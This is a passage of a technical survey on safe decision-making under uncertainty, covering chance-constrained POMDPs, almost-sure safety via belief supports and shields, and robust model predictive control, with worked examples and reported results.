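If the planning horizon is short and fixed, a standard search can solve an ordinary POMDP in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In 2019, Khonji, Jasour and Williams proved in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* that adding a limit on risk or cost makes the problem NP-hard, even if the agent can see the state and the horizon is only two steps. This means no known algorithm solves every instance of the constrained problem in polynomial time.

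The difficulty arises because all branches share one limit on risk. Suppose chance puts the agent in one of three situations, and in each it can either gamble or play safe. Gambling in the first adds 9 to the expected reward and 3 percentage points to the run's risk of failure. Gambling in the second or third adds 7 to the reward and 2.5 points to the risk. If the limit is 5%, the best policy gambles in both the second and third situations, for a total of 14, although the first gamble has the highest reward and the best ratio of reward to risk. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional item. Khonji and colleagues prove their result by translating knapsack problems into CC-POMDPs.

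The example becomes easy if the agent may randomise. It can always take the first gamble and take the second 80% of the time, which reaches the 5% limit exactly and gives an average reward of 14.6. Khonji and colleagues look for deterministic policies because, they argue, users rarely trust random decisions in safety-critical systems.

They also show how to rewrite any CC-POMDP as a C-POMDP. A failure ends the run, so each run contains at most one, and the expected number of failures equals the probability of failure. For every sequence of actions and observations, the planner can compute in advance how much risk the last action adds. A plan's total risk is the sum of these amounts over the sequences it includes. This sum behaves like an expected cost, so any C-POMDP algorithm can handle it.

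Khonji and colleagues then give an approximation scheme that stays within the risk limit and achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible reward, for any ε the user chooses. It rounds the rewards to multiples of a small unit and records in a table the lowest risk at which each part of the tree can reach each total reward. The risks stay exact, so the rounding can reduce the reward but cannot make the plan exceed the risk limit. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and in the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With 4 actions and 5 observations, it contains about 670,000 action sequences for a horizon of five steps and about 2 trillion for ten.

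A plan may also use up its risk budget before the horizon ends, leaving no further action allowed. Khonji and colleagues suggest treating this as a switch to a safe manoeuvre. An underwater glider, for example, can change its buoyancy and float to the surface at any time. The guarantee then depends on such a manoeuvre being available, and a car in the middle of a motorway has no equally simple manoeuvre.

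### Deleting dangerous actions from a search tree

A robot that has to act within seconds can't examine the complete tree. Zhitnikov and Indelman use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures one at a time and tries promising actions most often. Unlike a CC-POMDP, they require every belief that the agent can reach within the horizon to give the safe states at least a chosen probability, such as 99%, so a safer branch can't offset a riskier one. But the limit applies to each step separately, so at a level of 99% the risk over 100 steps could still be as high as 63%.

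The planner represents each belief by a cloud of sample states, called particles. Each time it extends the tree, it goes through the following steps:

1. It removes the particles that are in unsafe states, since a robot that is still operating must have survived so far, and resamples the others to restore the original number.
2. It applies a candidate action to the particles and checks whether enough of them are safe, before taking any observation into account.
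3. It simulates an observation, updates the belief and checks again.
4. If either check fails, it deletes the action along with everything below it in the tree, removes the action's contribution from the value estimates further up, and tries another action.

The last step corrects a distortion in ordinary tree search, which estimates an action's value by averaging over the later actions it has tried, including dangerous ones that the agent would never choose. Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their planner with the dual-ascent planner of Jamgochian and colleagues, which keeps dangerous actions in its averages. In one test, a simulated robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden area. Under the dual-ascent planner, the robot moved as far as possible from the forbidden area and never reached the exit.

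In another test, the robot started between positions 6 and 8 on a line and had to stop near 0, with a pit between 1 and 3 and a cliff just beyond the goal. The robot could reach the goal area in a single jump, but its uncertainty about its position was wider than that area. With few simulations per decision, the robot crashed in 16 of 70 trials using the dual-ascent planner and in none using the new planner. No crashes in 70 trials is still compatible with a true crash rate of about 4%.

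Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that, in a modified version of their algorithm, the estimated value of each action converges in probability to its optimal value under the constraint, at an exponential rate, as the number of simulations grows. The proof requires bounded rewards and a sampling method that has some chance of finding nearly optimal actions. They can't give a convergence rate for the safety constraint itself. They also assume that if the sampled version of the constraint converges, it converges to the true one, and they ignore the error from representing a belief by particles.

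If planning stops early, the guarantee covers only the part of the tree that the planner has built. Every belief in that part has passed the checks, but an observation that the planner never simulated may still lead to an unsafe belief. Suppose 2% of the observations that can follow an action do so. A planner that simulates 20 observations will miss all the unsafe ones with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The check before the observation helps because it covers the average over all possible observations, but that average can be safe even when a rare observation leads to an unsafe belief.

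More simulation creates the opposite problem when the noise is unbounded. Every action eventually produces a simulated belief that fails the check, so the planner deletes every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore truncate the motion noise in their model, so their planner needs the same kind of bound as a hard constraint does.

### Learning to estimate the risk

ConstrainedZero, built by Moss and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate the risk beyond the part of the tree it has searched. The network takes in the mean and spread of the belief and outputs the expected reward, a preference for each action, and the probability of failure. Moss and colleagues train it on simulated runs, each labelled by whether it ended in failure, and then use the improved network to generate new runs.

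During the search, ConstrainedZero combines the immediate risk p with the later risk p′ as p + (1 − p)p′. The formula is exact if p′ is the risk of later failure given survival of the immediate step. But Moss and colleagues derive it by assuming that the two failures are independent, the same assumption that gave 0.75 for the bridges.

The search also adjusts its risk threshold, using a method adapted from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting error margins on predictions. The threshold starts at the designer's target, Δ₀. When the estimated risk of an action exceeds the threshold, the search raises the threshold by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a step size. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold by ηΔ₀. At a target of 1%, one increase is as large as 99 decreases. The search keeps the threshold high enough to allow at least one action and never applies a threshold below the target.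 An agent may therefore take an action whose estimated risk is above the designer's target.

The table shows the share of 100 simulated runs that ended in failure, with the adjustable threshold and with a threshold fixed at the target. In the first problem, the agent must find its position and stop at a goal. The second is modelled on the aircraft system ACAS X, and the third is about storing carbon dioxide underground.

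| Problem | Target | Adjustable threshold | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The stricter rule led to more failures. One likely reason is that a fixed threshold can rule out every action the search has tried, which leaves the search no sensible way to choose among them.

On the first problem, Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with a version that used penalties instead. They tried penalties between 10 and 1,000, and none gave a better combination of reward and safety than ConstrainedZero, which met the target without that tuning.

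These results cannot confirm a 1% limit, because an agent with a true failure rate of 3% would fail at most once in 100 runs about a fifth of the time. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the threshold while using approximate estimates may cause deviations from the target. Zhitnikov and Indelman add that nobody knows how large the network's error will be when real conditions differ from the simulation.

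### Failing on purpose

Even an exact limit on the probability of failure over the whole run can lead to strange behaviour, including in agents that always know the state. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) study such agents in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, where they must minimise their expected cost while staying safe with at least a given probability.

In the simplest example, one action has zero cost but always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and stays safe half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%. The lowest-cost policy that meets this requirement chooses each action half the time, which gives exactly 25% safety and an expected cost of 0.5. The agent therefore chooses an action that is certain to fail half the time in order to reduce its expected cost, although always choosing the other action would double its probability of safety.

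Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the cost of safe runs, since a crashed drone's battery use doesn't matter. A policy then can't lower its cost by failing on purpose. To find the best policy, they include the accumulated cost in the state, which turns the problem into a constrained decision process that dynamic programming can solve. In a simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed at least 60% of the time, this reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7.

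An agent can have an incentive to fail if failing lets it avoid negative rewards. In the chance-constrained POMDP (CC-POMDP) of Khonji and colleagues, rewards are never negative and the agent can't act after a failure, so it gains nothing by failing.

Schmid and colleagues' method would need major changes to handle a hidden state, because its policies depend on the exact state and the exact cost so far. An agent with noisy sensors may know neither, since the cost can depend on the state, and it may not detect that it has already failed. It would have to maintain a joint belief over its state, its accumulated cost and whether a failure has occurred. Schmid and colleagues handle continuous states by dividing them into a grid, and they prove bounds on how much this approximation can reduce safety. But a grid is rarely practical for beliefs, because a belief over only 100 cells is a point in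 a 99-dimensional space.

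## When can a POMDP policy guarantee that danger is never reached?

With Gaussian noise, no policy can reduce the probability of failure to zero, but a policy often can in a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations. An algorithm can determine whether any policy for such a model keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at exactly zero, and can construct one if it exists. The algorithm requires only a description of which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities. This guarantee is the best answer to the claim that POMDPs can't handle hard constraints, since in a finite model a failure probability of zero rules out every possible unsafe path.

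### Keeping track of what is possible

Suppose an agent's current belief support is B, so it may be in any state in B and in no other. It takes action a and observes o. Its new support is

B′ = all states s′ for which some s in B has T(s, a, s′) > 0 and Z(s′, a, o) > 0

This is the usual belief update with every probability reduced to "zero" or "above zero". Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a graph of these supports to decide whether an almost surely safe policy exists. The method comes down to four steps:

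1. List every support, and link each one to all the supports that could follow it, depending on the action and the observation.
2. Delete every support that contains an unsafe state.
3. Delete every support in which each action could lead to a deleted support.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to delete.

The agent chooses its action but not its observation, so an action is acceptable only if every support that could follow it remains. If the starting support remains at the end, the agent will never reach an unsafe state as long as it picks an acceptable action at each step. If the starting support has been removed, every policy has a possible run that reaches an unsafe state. The procedure always finishes, because n states have at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports.

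Step 3 can delete a support even if each state in it would be safe on its own. For example, suppose a robot that can't stop is approaching a fork in a tunnel, where one branch ends in a deep shaft. If the robot knows which branch that is, it can take the other, but if it doesn't, either branch may lead to the shaft, so no action is acceptable.

A safe policy may also need memory. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses a small maze in which three branches lead down from a corridor. The middle branch ends at the goal, and the branches at either end of the corridor end in traps. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so the upper cells of the three branches look identical. It has to go up in an outer branch and down in the middle one, and no rule based on the current observation alone can do both. An agent that tracks its support,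 the set of states it could be in, can go up, recognise its end of the corridor, walk to the middle and then go down, knowing which branch it is in.

### Why a 99.5% belief is not enough

In the tiger problem, an agent that has not yet opened a door has three possible supports: left only, right only, or both. After three agreeing signals from a sensor that is right 85% of the time, its belief is

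0.85³ ÷ (0.85³ + 0.15³) ≈ 99.5%

Both sides are still in the support, so the procedure allows only listening. It would do the same if the sensor were right 99.9999% of the time.

Now suppose the sensor is silent nine times out of ten but never wrong. A single signal removes one side from the support, so the agent can open the safe door without risk. The chance that the sensor is still silent after 50 attempts is about 0.5%, and it shrinks towards zero with more attempts, so the agent eventually opens the safe door with probability 1. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that keeps the usual noisy signals and adds rare ones that can occur only when the tiger is on a particular side. A rare signal also rules out one side, so the agent again eventually opens the safe door with probability 1.

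For almost-sure safety, a sensor's accuracy therefore matters less than which errors it can make. A detector that often raised false alarms but never missed a tiger would also be good enough, because any door without an alarm would be safe.

The guarantee depends on the model's zero probabilities being correct, which is hard to justify for real sensors. If one signal in 1,000 is wrong, the agent opens the tiger's door in one run out of 1,000 while its model puts the risk at zero. More listening can't correct the error, because Bayes' rule multiplies the excluded side's probability, which is already zero. At best, a later signal contradicts the first. No state is then consistent with the agent's history, so the support of its belief is empty, which shows that the model is wrong.

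### Certainty is easier to compute than 95%

Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether a POMDP has a policy that stays safe with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, and so is deciding whether it has one that reaches a goal with probability 1. Algorithms can solve both problems in exponential time, but none can solve every instance of either in polynomial time.

Checking whether a policy can stay safe with high probability is harder than checking whether it can stay safe with certainty, even though the requirement is weaker. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy stays safe forever with a probability above a threshold such as 95%. Chatterjee and colleagues note that even approximating the highest achievable probability is undecidable. The threshold question is harder because it depends on exact beliefs, of which there are infinitely many, whereas the certainty question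 involves only a finite graph of supports. The chance-constrained planners in the previous section avoid this problem by fixing a horizon, which makes the tree of possible futures finite.

If policies can make the probability of staying safe forever arbitrarily close to 1, then some policy makes it exactly 1. Suppose instead that no policy is safe with probability 1, which means the procedure has deleted the starting support. Let N be the number of supports, and let η be the smallest positive probability of any starting state or of any transition together with its observation. Whatever the agent does, some path leads to an unsafe state in fewer than N steps. The probability of that path is a product of at most N factors, each at least η. Every policy therefore fails with probability at least ηᴺ, so the probability of safety can't get closer to 1 than 1 − ηᴺ. Chatterjee and colleagues use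 a similar argument in one of their proofs.

The gap can be far too small to matter in practice. With 10 states and η = 0.1, the argument guarantees only that the failure probability is at least 10⁻¹⁰²³. The result applies only to safety. In the tiger problem with the 85% sensor, the agent can bring its chance of opening the correct door as close to 1 as it likes by listening longer, but no policy makes it exactly 1.

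Almost-sure safety can also require a very large memory. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent enters one of several loops without knowing which. The loops' lengths are the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each loop has its own numbered action that is fatal at the loop's last position, and an "exit" action is fatal everywhere except at a last position. With the first four loops, some numbered action is safe at every step up to the 209th. At the 210th, the agent is at the last position whichever loop it is in, so exit is the only safe choice. The agent therefore has to count to 210. With ten loops, which have 129 positions in total, it has to count to about 6.5 billion.

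At each step before that, the agent returns to the start with probability one half. Even with four loops, its chance of reaching the 210th step in one attempt is about 1 in 10⁶³. A chance constraint would let the agent ignore an event this unlikely, but almost-sure safety does not.

For some long-term goals, supports don't give a planner enough information. Belly and colleagues describe a problem in which the agent must gamble infinitely often but may lose only finitely many times. It can do this by waiting longer before each gamble, so that its chance of losing halves every time. The support is the same before every gamble, so it doesn't show that the odds are improving. Whether a policy can achieve such goals with probability 1 is undecidable in general. Belly and colleagues show that the question becomes decidable if every transition has some chance of producing a signal that reveals the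 new state.

### From safe supports to shields

The supports that remain after the deletions form a winning region, a set of supports from which the agent can always meet the requirement. If the agent must also reach a goal, Junges and colleagues require every support in the region to have a path to the goal that stays inside the region.

A shield uses the winning region to restrict another decision-maker's actions. At each step it updates the support, computes which supports could follow each action, and blocks any action that could lead outside the region. The decision-maker can be a neural network, a planner or a random number generator, since the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how it picks among the remaining actions. Safety alone doesn't ensure that the agent reaches the goal, because it could move in safe circles forever. The agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps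 trying every allowed action whenever it returns to the same support.

The number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states. A rock-collecting problem in Junges and colleagues' tests has 816 states, and therefore about 10²⁴⁵ sets of states. All states in a support have to match the latest observation, which reduces the number to about 8 × 10²⁵, still far too many to list.

Junges and colleagues avoid listing the supports (the sets of states the agent might be in). They use a solver for logical formulas to find a simple policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone and succeeds from at least some supports. Reaching one of those supports then counts as reaching the goal, which makes further simple policies possible, and the search continues until the solver finds no more. The program stores only the largest successful supports, because a policy that works for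 a set of possible states also works for any subset.

Every support this search finds is winning, but the search can miss some. The resulting shield may therefore be too cautious, but it is never unsafe in the model. The rock problem took 753 seconds on a laptop.

The number of states is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. One test problem has 13,021 states and 8,584 observations and another has 65 states and 4 observations, yet both have about 3 × 10¹⁷ supports. An agent that can observe very little has to track many more combinations of states.

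### What the model has to include

A shield needs a list of the possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues state that if the list of transitions is exactly right, a shield computed from it guarantees safety and, for an agent that keeps trying every allowed action, eventual arrival at the goal. They add that if the only aim is to avoid danger, the list may include transitions that never happen. These make the shield more cautious but not less safe, though they can invalidate a guarantee about reaching the goal because the planned route may rely on one of them.

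A missing transition is much more serious. If a robot's wheels can slip by two cells but the model allows only one, the shield may fail to block an unsafe move next to a pit. How often the missing slip happens makes no difference to the proof.

Transitions are especially easy to miss when engineers divide a continuous system into cells. Suppose the cart from the first section is somewhere between 8.5 and 9, the input is 0.5, and the disturbance lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Its next position is between 8.8 and 9.7. With cells of width 0.5, the model needs transitions to three cells: 8.5 to 9, 9 to 9.5, and 9.5 to 10. An engineer who simulates only the middle of the starting cell, 8.75, gets positions between 9.05 and 9.45 and records only the transition to the second cell. The shield would then be provably safe only for the model, which omits two transitions the real cart can make.

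Including every possible transition solves this problem but adds uncertainty at each step, since the model treats the cart as if it could be anywhere in its cell. Smaller cells reduce the extra uncertainty but increase the number of states. Six variables with 100 intervals each give 10¹² states. For continuous systems, engineers therefore often use set-membership estimation, which tracks all states consistent with bounded errors, together with safety filters that adjust continuous inputs.

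If the disturbance is Gaussian, a complete list of transitions must contain one from every cell to every other cell, including those beyond the wall. The procedure then deletes every belief support, and the empty winning region means that no policy can be almost surely safe in that model. The designer has to accept some risk, justify a bound on the noise, or change the system, for example by adding a better sensor or a safe way to stop.

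### Shields for agents that learn

Shields are well suited to reinforcement learning because an agent that learns by trial and error normally has to experience disasters before it learns to avoid them. Carr and colleagues tested shields in six simulated grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a field of traps or reaching an exit while a faster robot chases the agent. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation possible per episode. The table shows the average number of violations across the six worlds for agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm.

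| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, provided the implementation is correct. The last two rows are more informative because they show how much of the shield's behaviour the agent has learned. An agent whose shield is removed abruptly has had little reason to learn which actions are dangerous. Phasing the shield out teaches the agent much of this, but some violations remain, so the guarantee ends when the shield is gone.

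Shields also helped the agents learn. In the world with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps. In another world, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner and earned an average reward of −100, while the best possible policy earned 991. The benefit was small in the chase, where the shield often blocked nothing. A random agent there reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

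Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. These agents learned faster in several of the worlds but still made unsafe choices. The support contains the states an agent may be in now, but it doesn't show which actions could lead to a trap several steps later.

### Shields for agents that plan

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, a widely used Monte Carlo tree search algorithm that represents beliefs by particles. In the introductory example, a robot in a grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and overshoots by one cell with probability 0.2. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step, and only −5 for hitting an obstacle. Without a shield, POMCP can send the robot into an obstacle.

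They compared a shield that checks the available actions only once, before the simulations begin, with one that also checks every simulated step. Checking every step keeps dangerous futures out of the value estimates, as in Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner. On a refuelling problem with 470 states, the average reward was −262 with the first shield and 905 with the second.

For some problems, computing a shield for the whole model took too long, so Sheng and colleagues also divided the map into rooms. They computed a winning region for the room with the goal, treated the entrances to that region as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and worked outwards. The table shows averages over ten runs for POMCP without a shield and with room-by-room shields that check every simulated step. The shielded runs never entered an unsafe state.

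| Problem | States | Unsafe states entered, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 964 |
| Refuelling | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 918 |
| Refuelling | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | 934 |
| Collecting rocks | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 1,062 |
| Collecting rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | 540 |

Enforcing safety barely reduced the return in the first problem but cut it by nearly half in the last. In the larger refuelling problem, the shield greatly improved the return, probably because it kept the planner from spending time on futures in which the robot ran out of fuel.

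POMCP tracks possible states with a random sample of particles, which can miss a state that belongs to the support. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 independent particles misses it about 37% of the time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this can let an unsafe action through, and they rely on using enough particles to prevent it. A strict guarantee requires the shield to update the support from the list of possible transitions, with particles used only to estimate rewards.

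In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) develop the idea of dividing the model further. They split it by location or by feature, such as fuel and collisions, compute a shield for each part, and allow only actions that every relevant shield accepts. This cut the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds in a trap-filled grid with 101 states, and from 1,510 to 213 seconds in a pursuit problem with 10,368 states.

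They describe the method as working in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. The improvement looks smaller where they report the sizes of the complete models. There, the largest problems their method solved had about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest for which a single shield was feasible. The number of supports may have grown much more.

Dividing a model can also make a shield more cautious. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which a robot's only safe route out of a room goes back through the previous room. A shield for the whole map finds this route, but the room-by-room method doesn't, so it treats the robot as having no safe way out. Combining shields can also leave the robot with no permitted action when it doesn't know which of two rooms it is in, for example if one room's shield allows only a move east and the other's only a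 move west. The 2025 proof that the combined shield never permits a dangerous action does not rule this out.

### A guaranteed minimum payoff

A designer can also set a hard minimum on the reward. In guaranteed payoff optimisation, which Sheng and colleagues mention as related work, the agent maximises its expected return using only policies that earn at least a payoff of τ with probability 1. Unlike in a C-POMDP, lucky runs can't offset unlucky ones, because the minimum applies to every run.

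This makes the necessary penalty depend only on how much a run can earn, and no longer on the probability of the least likely crash. Suppose a run has a fixed length and can earn at most 50, the penalty for a crash is 100, and τ is −40. Any run with a crash earns at most −50, so no admissible policy can risk one.

Discounting can undo this protection. Take the tiger problem with the 85% sensor, a discount factor of 0.95 and runs that end when the agent opens a door. Listening forever gives a total of −20, and opening the tiger's door after k rounds of listening gives −20 − 80 × 0.95ᵏ. If τ is −25, the agent may not open a door at first. After 55 rounds, however, discounting has shrunk the penalty so much that even the worst outcome is above −25, and the agent can open the tiger's door without breaking the guarantee. A limit on discounted payoff is therefore not a reliable substitute for a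 list of forbidden states.

### Guessing a policy and checking it

When no policy is almost surely safe, the belief support alone doesn't determine the highest achievable probability of staying safe. Suppose an agent is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and can't tell them apart. State 2 is safe forever, while in state 1 each step leads to disaster with probability one half. The agent therefore stays safe forever with probability 0.5. After 20 steps without disaster, it is almost certainly in state 2, with odds of about a million to one, but state 1 is still in the support, so the shield has no action it can allow.

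In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) look for policies that stay safe forever with a probability above a chosen threshold. Since the problem is undecidable, no method can always find such a policy or prove that there is none. But they prove that if any policy exceeds the threshold, so does some policy with finite memory. This makes it reasonable to search for a finite-state controller, a machine that picks an action based on its current memory state and the latest observation.

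Their method combines a planner that makes good guesses with a checker that makes none:

1. A sampling-based planner suggests an action for particular histories of actions and observations.
2. A learning algorithm generalises these suggestions into a finite-state controller.
3. A model checker calculates the controller's probability of staying safe forever.
4. If the probability is too low, the model checker returns runs that end in failure. The learning algorithm finds where the controller departed from the planner's advice, corrects it and tries again.

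Planner errors don't endanger the guarantee, because a controller built from a bad policy fails the check. Checking a controller is also much easier than searching for one, since a fixed controller leaves no decisions to make and the model checker can analyse the result in polynomial time. The method is certain to finish if the planner's policy meets the threshold and needs only finite memory. Otherwise, it may run forever.

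In a small example, a robot in a grid sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. A controller with four memory states moves the robot right three times, then alternates between two safe cells of different colours. The probability that all three moves succeed is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the robot stays safe forever with at least that probability.

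This guarantee depends on the exact probabilities, unlike a shield's. If the moves actually succeed with probability 0.8, the robot reaches the safe cells as planned in only 51% of runs, even though the same transitions are possible.

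## How does model predictive control enforce a hard limit?

Computing a shield in advance is rarely practical for a continuous system with many variables. MPC instead looks for a single plan from the current state that respects every limit. It can guarantee safety if finding such a plan at one step ensures that another will exist at the next. This guarantee assumes that the controller measures the state exactly, and estimation errors require further margins.

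Consider a vehicle on a straight track that must not pass position 10. In each step its position p changes by its speed v, and the controller can change v by at most 1. If the vehicle's task is to get close to 10, the planning problem for n steps is:

minimise (p₁ − 10)² + … + (pₙ − 10)²

subject to

- p₀ and v₀ = the measured position and speed
- pᵢ₊₁ = pᵢ + vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + uᵢ (the dynamics)
- −1 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1 (the input limit)
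- pᵢ ≤ 10 (the position limit)
- vₙ = 0 (the terminal condition)

### A plan that keeps to the limits and still fails

Without the terminal condition, the controller can run into a planning problem that has no solution. If the vehicle starts at position 5 with speed 3 and brakes as hard as it can, a two-step plan takes it to 8 and then to 10. Both positions are allowed, so the solver accepts the plan. The vehicle moves to 8, and its speed drops to 2. Its next position is 10 whatever the controller does, because a new input changes the speed first and the position only one step later. Its speed at 10 will be at least 1, so it will then move to 11 or beyond, which is not allowed. The planning problem at position 8 therefore has no solution.

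The table shows full braking from two starting positions.

| Step | Start at 5: position | Start at 4: position | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 |

Stopping from speed 3 takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units of track. With the terminal condition, the solver therefore finds no plan from position 5, however long the horizon, so the danger is apparent at the start. A controller that had always used the condition would never have reached position 5 at speed 3. From position 4 at the same speed, a three-step plan stops the vehicle exactly at the limit.

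### Reusing the old plan

A plan doesn't have to end at rest. It has to end in a terminal set, for which the designer also specifies a terminal controller that picks an input for each state in the set. They have to meet two conditions:

- Every state in the set, together with the input the terminal controller picks there, respects the limits.
- That input always leads to another state in the set.

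For the vehicle, the terminal set can contain every position up to 10 at speed 0, and the terminal controller leaves the speed unchanged. The *C21 MPC Lecture Notes* show that the standard proof of recursive feasibility needs exactly these conditions. Suppose the solver has found inputs u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ that lead through the states x₁, …, xₙ, with xₙ in the terminal set.

1. The controller applies u₀. The model is exact, so the system arrives at x₁ as planned.
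2. The remaining inputs u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ still lead from x₁ to xₙ, and they still respect the limits.
3. The terminal controller supplies one more input at xₙ. It respects the limits and leads to a state in the terminal set.

The shortened old plan plus this extra input is a solution to the new problem. The same argument applies at every later step, so if the first problem has a solution, they all do. The controller only applies the first input of a plan that respects the limits, so the system respects them too. In the example, the vehicle that started at 4 is now at 7 with two braking inputs left. Appending an input of 0 gives positions 9, 10 and 10.

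The solver may find a better plan than this leftover one, but safety doesn't require it to. Benders and colleagues point out that a controller could solve the problem once and follow the extended plan forever. Replanning improves performance. In one example from the lecture notes, a five-step plan had a predicted cost of 295.2, while the actual cost with replanning was 286.7, almost the lowest that any horizon could achieve.

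Small terminal sets make the controller reject safe starting states. At position 0 with speed 4, the vehicle needs four steps to brake and would stop exactly at 10, but a three-step plan can't bring it to rest. The designer can lengthen the horizon or enlarge the terminal set to include every state from which full braking works. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that if the terminal set is the largest possible, the controller accepts exactly the starting states in that set.

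*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the complications that this simple proof leaves out: disturbances, estimation errors, solvers that don't finish and changing constraints. For example, if the vehicle is at 7 with speed 2 and a new obstacle moves the limit from 10 to 9, it can no longer stop in time. A proof for moving obstacles needs an assumption about them. The usual one, described by Benders and colleagues, is that the designer knows regions certain to contain each obstacle over time. Outside structured environments, these regions tend to be large and the resulting plans cautious.

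### Leaving room for disturbances

A plan that stops the vehicle at exactly 10 has no margin for error. If a gust pushes the vehicle to 7.1 instead of the planned 7, the next optimization problem has no solution.

Many controllers ignore disturbances and rely on frequent replanning to correct small deviations. Benders and colleagues describe experiments in which a real robot avoided obstacles under an MPC scheme that didn't model disturbances. They attribute this to the distance the robot kept from obstacles, which the engineers had tuned well enough. Robust MPC instead calculates this distance from a bound on the disturbance.

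Take the cart from the first section, with position x, an input u between −1 and 1, a wall at 10, and a disturbance w between −0.2 and 0.2. The controller plans as if there were no disturbance, with planned positions z and planned inputs v, so that each planned position is the previous z plus v. If it simply applied v, the deviations could add up to 2 after ten steps. Instead, it also cancels the last deviation:

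u = v − (x − z)

next x = x + u + w = z + v + w = next z + w

After every step, the cart is off its plan by the latest disturbance and nothing else. The interval from z − 0.2 to z + 0.2 is therefore certain to contain the true position. These intervals form the tube around the plan. Both limits for the plan follow from it:

- The true position is at most z + 0.2, so it stays at or below 10 if z ≤ 9.8.
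- The true input differs from v by at most 0.2, so it stays between −1 and 1 if v stays between −0.8 and 0.8.

*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) applies the same rule to linear systems with several variables. It shrinks the state limits by the size of the tube and the input limits by the largest correction the feedback may need. The problem is then hardly more difficult to solve than it would be without disturbances, but the margins can take up much of the allowed range. In the paper's example, a disturbance of up to 0.5 acts on both position and speed. The feedback matrices imply that the plan's position limit shrinks from 1.85 to about 0.93, its speed limit from 2 to 1, and its input limit from 2.4 to about 1.5.

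The proof of recursive feasibility needs one change. Suppose the plan puts the cart at 9.8 and a gust carries it to 10. If the new plan had to start at the measured position, it would break the 9.8 limit immediately. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, let the solver choose where the plan starts. The plan can start at any z within 0.2 of the cart's true position, so the solver can keep 9.8 and the rest of the old plan. Benders and colleagues instead start from the measured state, with a margin that begins at zero and grows over the horizon. *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2025) states the kind of result robust methods aim for: if the problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at all later steps, for any admissible sequence of disturbances.

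The weak point is the assumption that disturbances are admissible, meaning that they stay within the chosen bounds. Benders and colleagues suggest recording disturbances and using the smallest and largest values as bounds. But if an engineer records 1,000 independent gusts and takes the strongest as the bound, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will be stronger. The designer therefore needs an extra margin or a physical reason for the bound.

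If the disturbance is Gaussian, no finite margin is enough, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) notes that recursive feasibility is then generally unattainable. Bounded disturbances don't guarantee recursive feasibility either if the plan only has to satisfy chance constraints. A plan that satisfies the limits with 95% probability may leave the controller without a solution in the other 5% of cases, so the designer has to add constraints.

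### When the dynamics are nonlinear

For a linear system, deviations develop the same way whatever the plan, so engineers can compute the tube once, in advance. In a nonlinear system, deviations depend on the plan. For example, a one-degree steering error takes a fast car further off course than a slow one. Controllers usually approximate the deviations with a linear model around the plan, so the tube must also cover the approximation error.

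Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, bound the combined effect of this error and the disturbance by

μτ² + W
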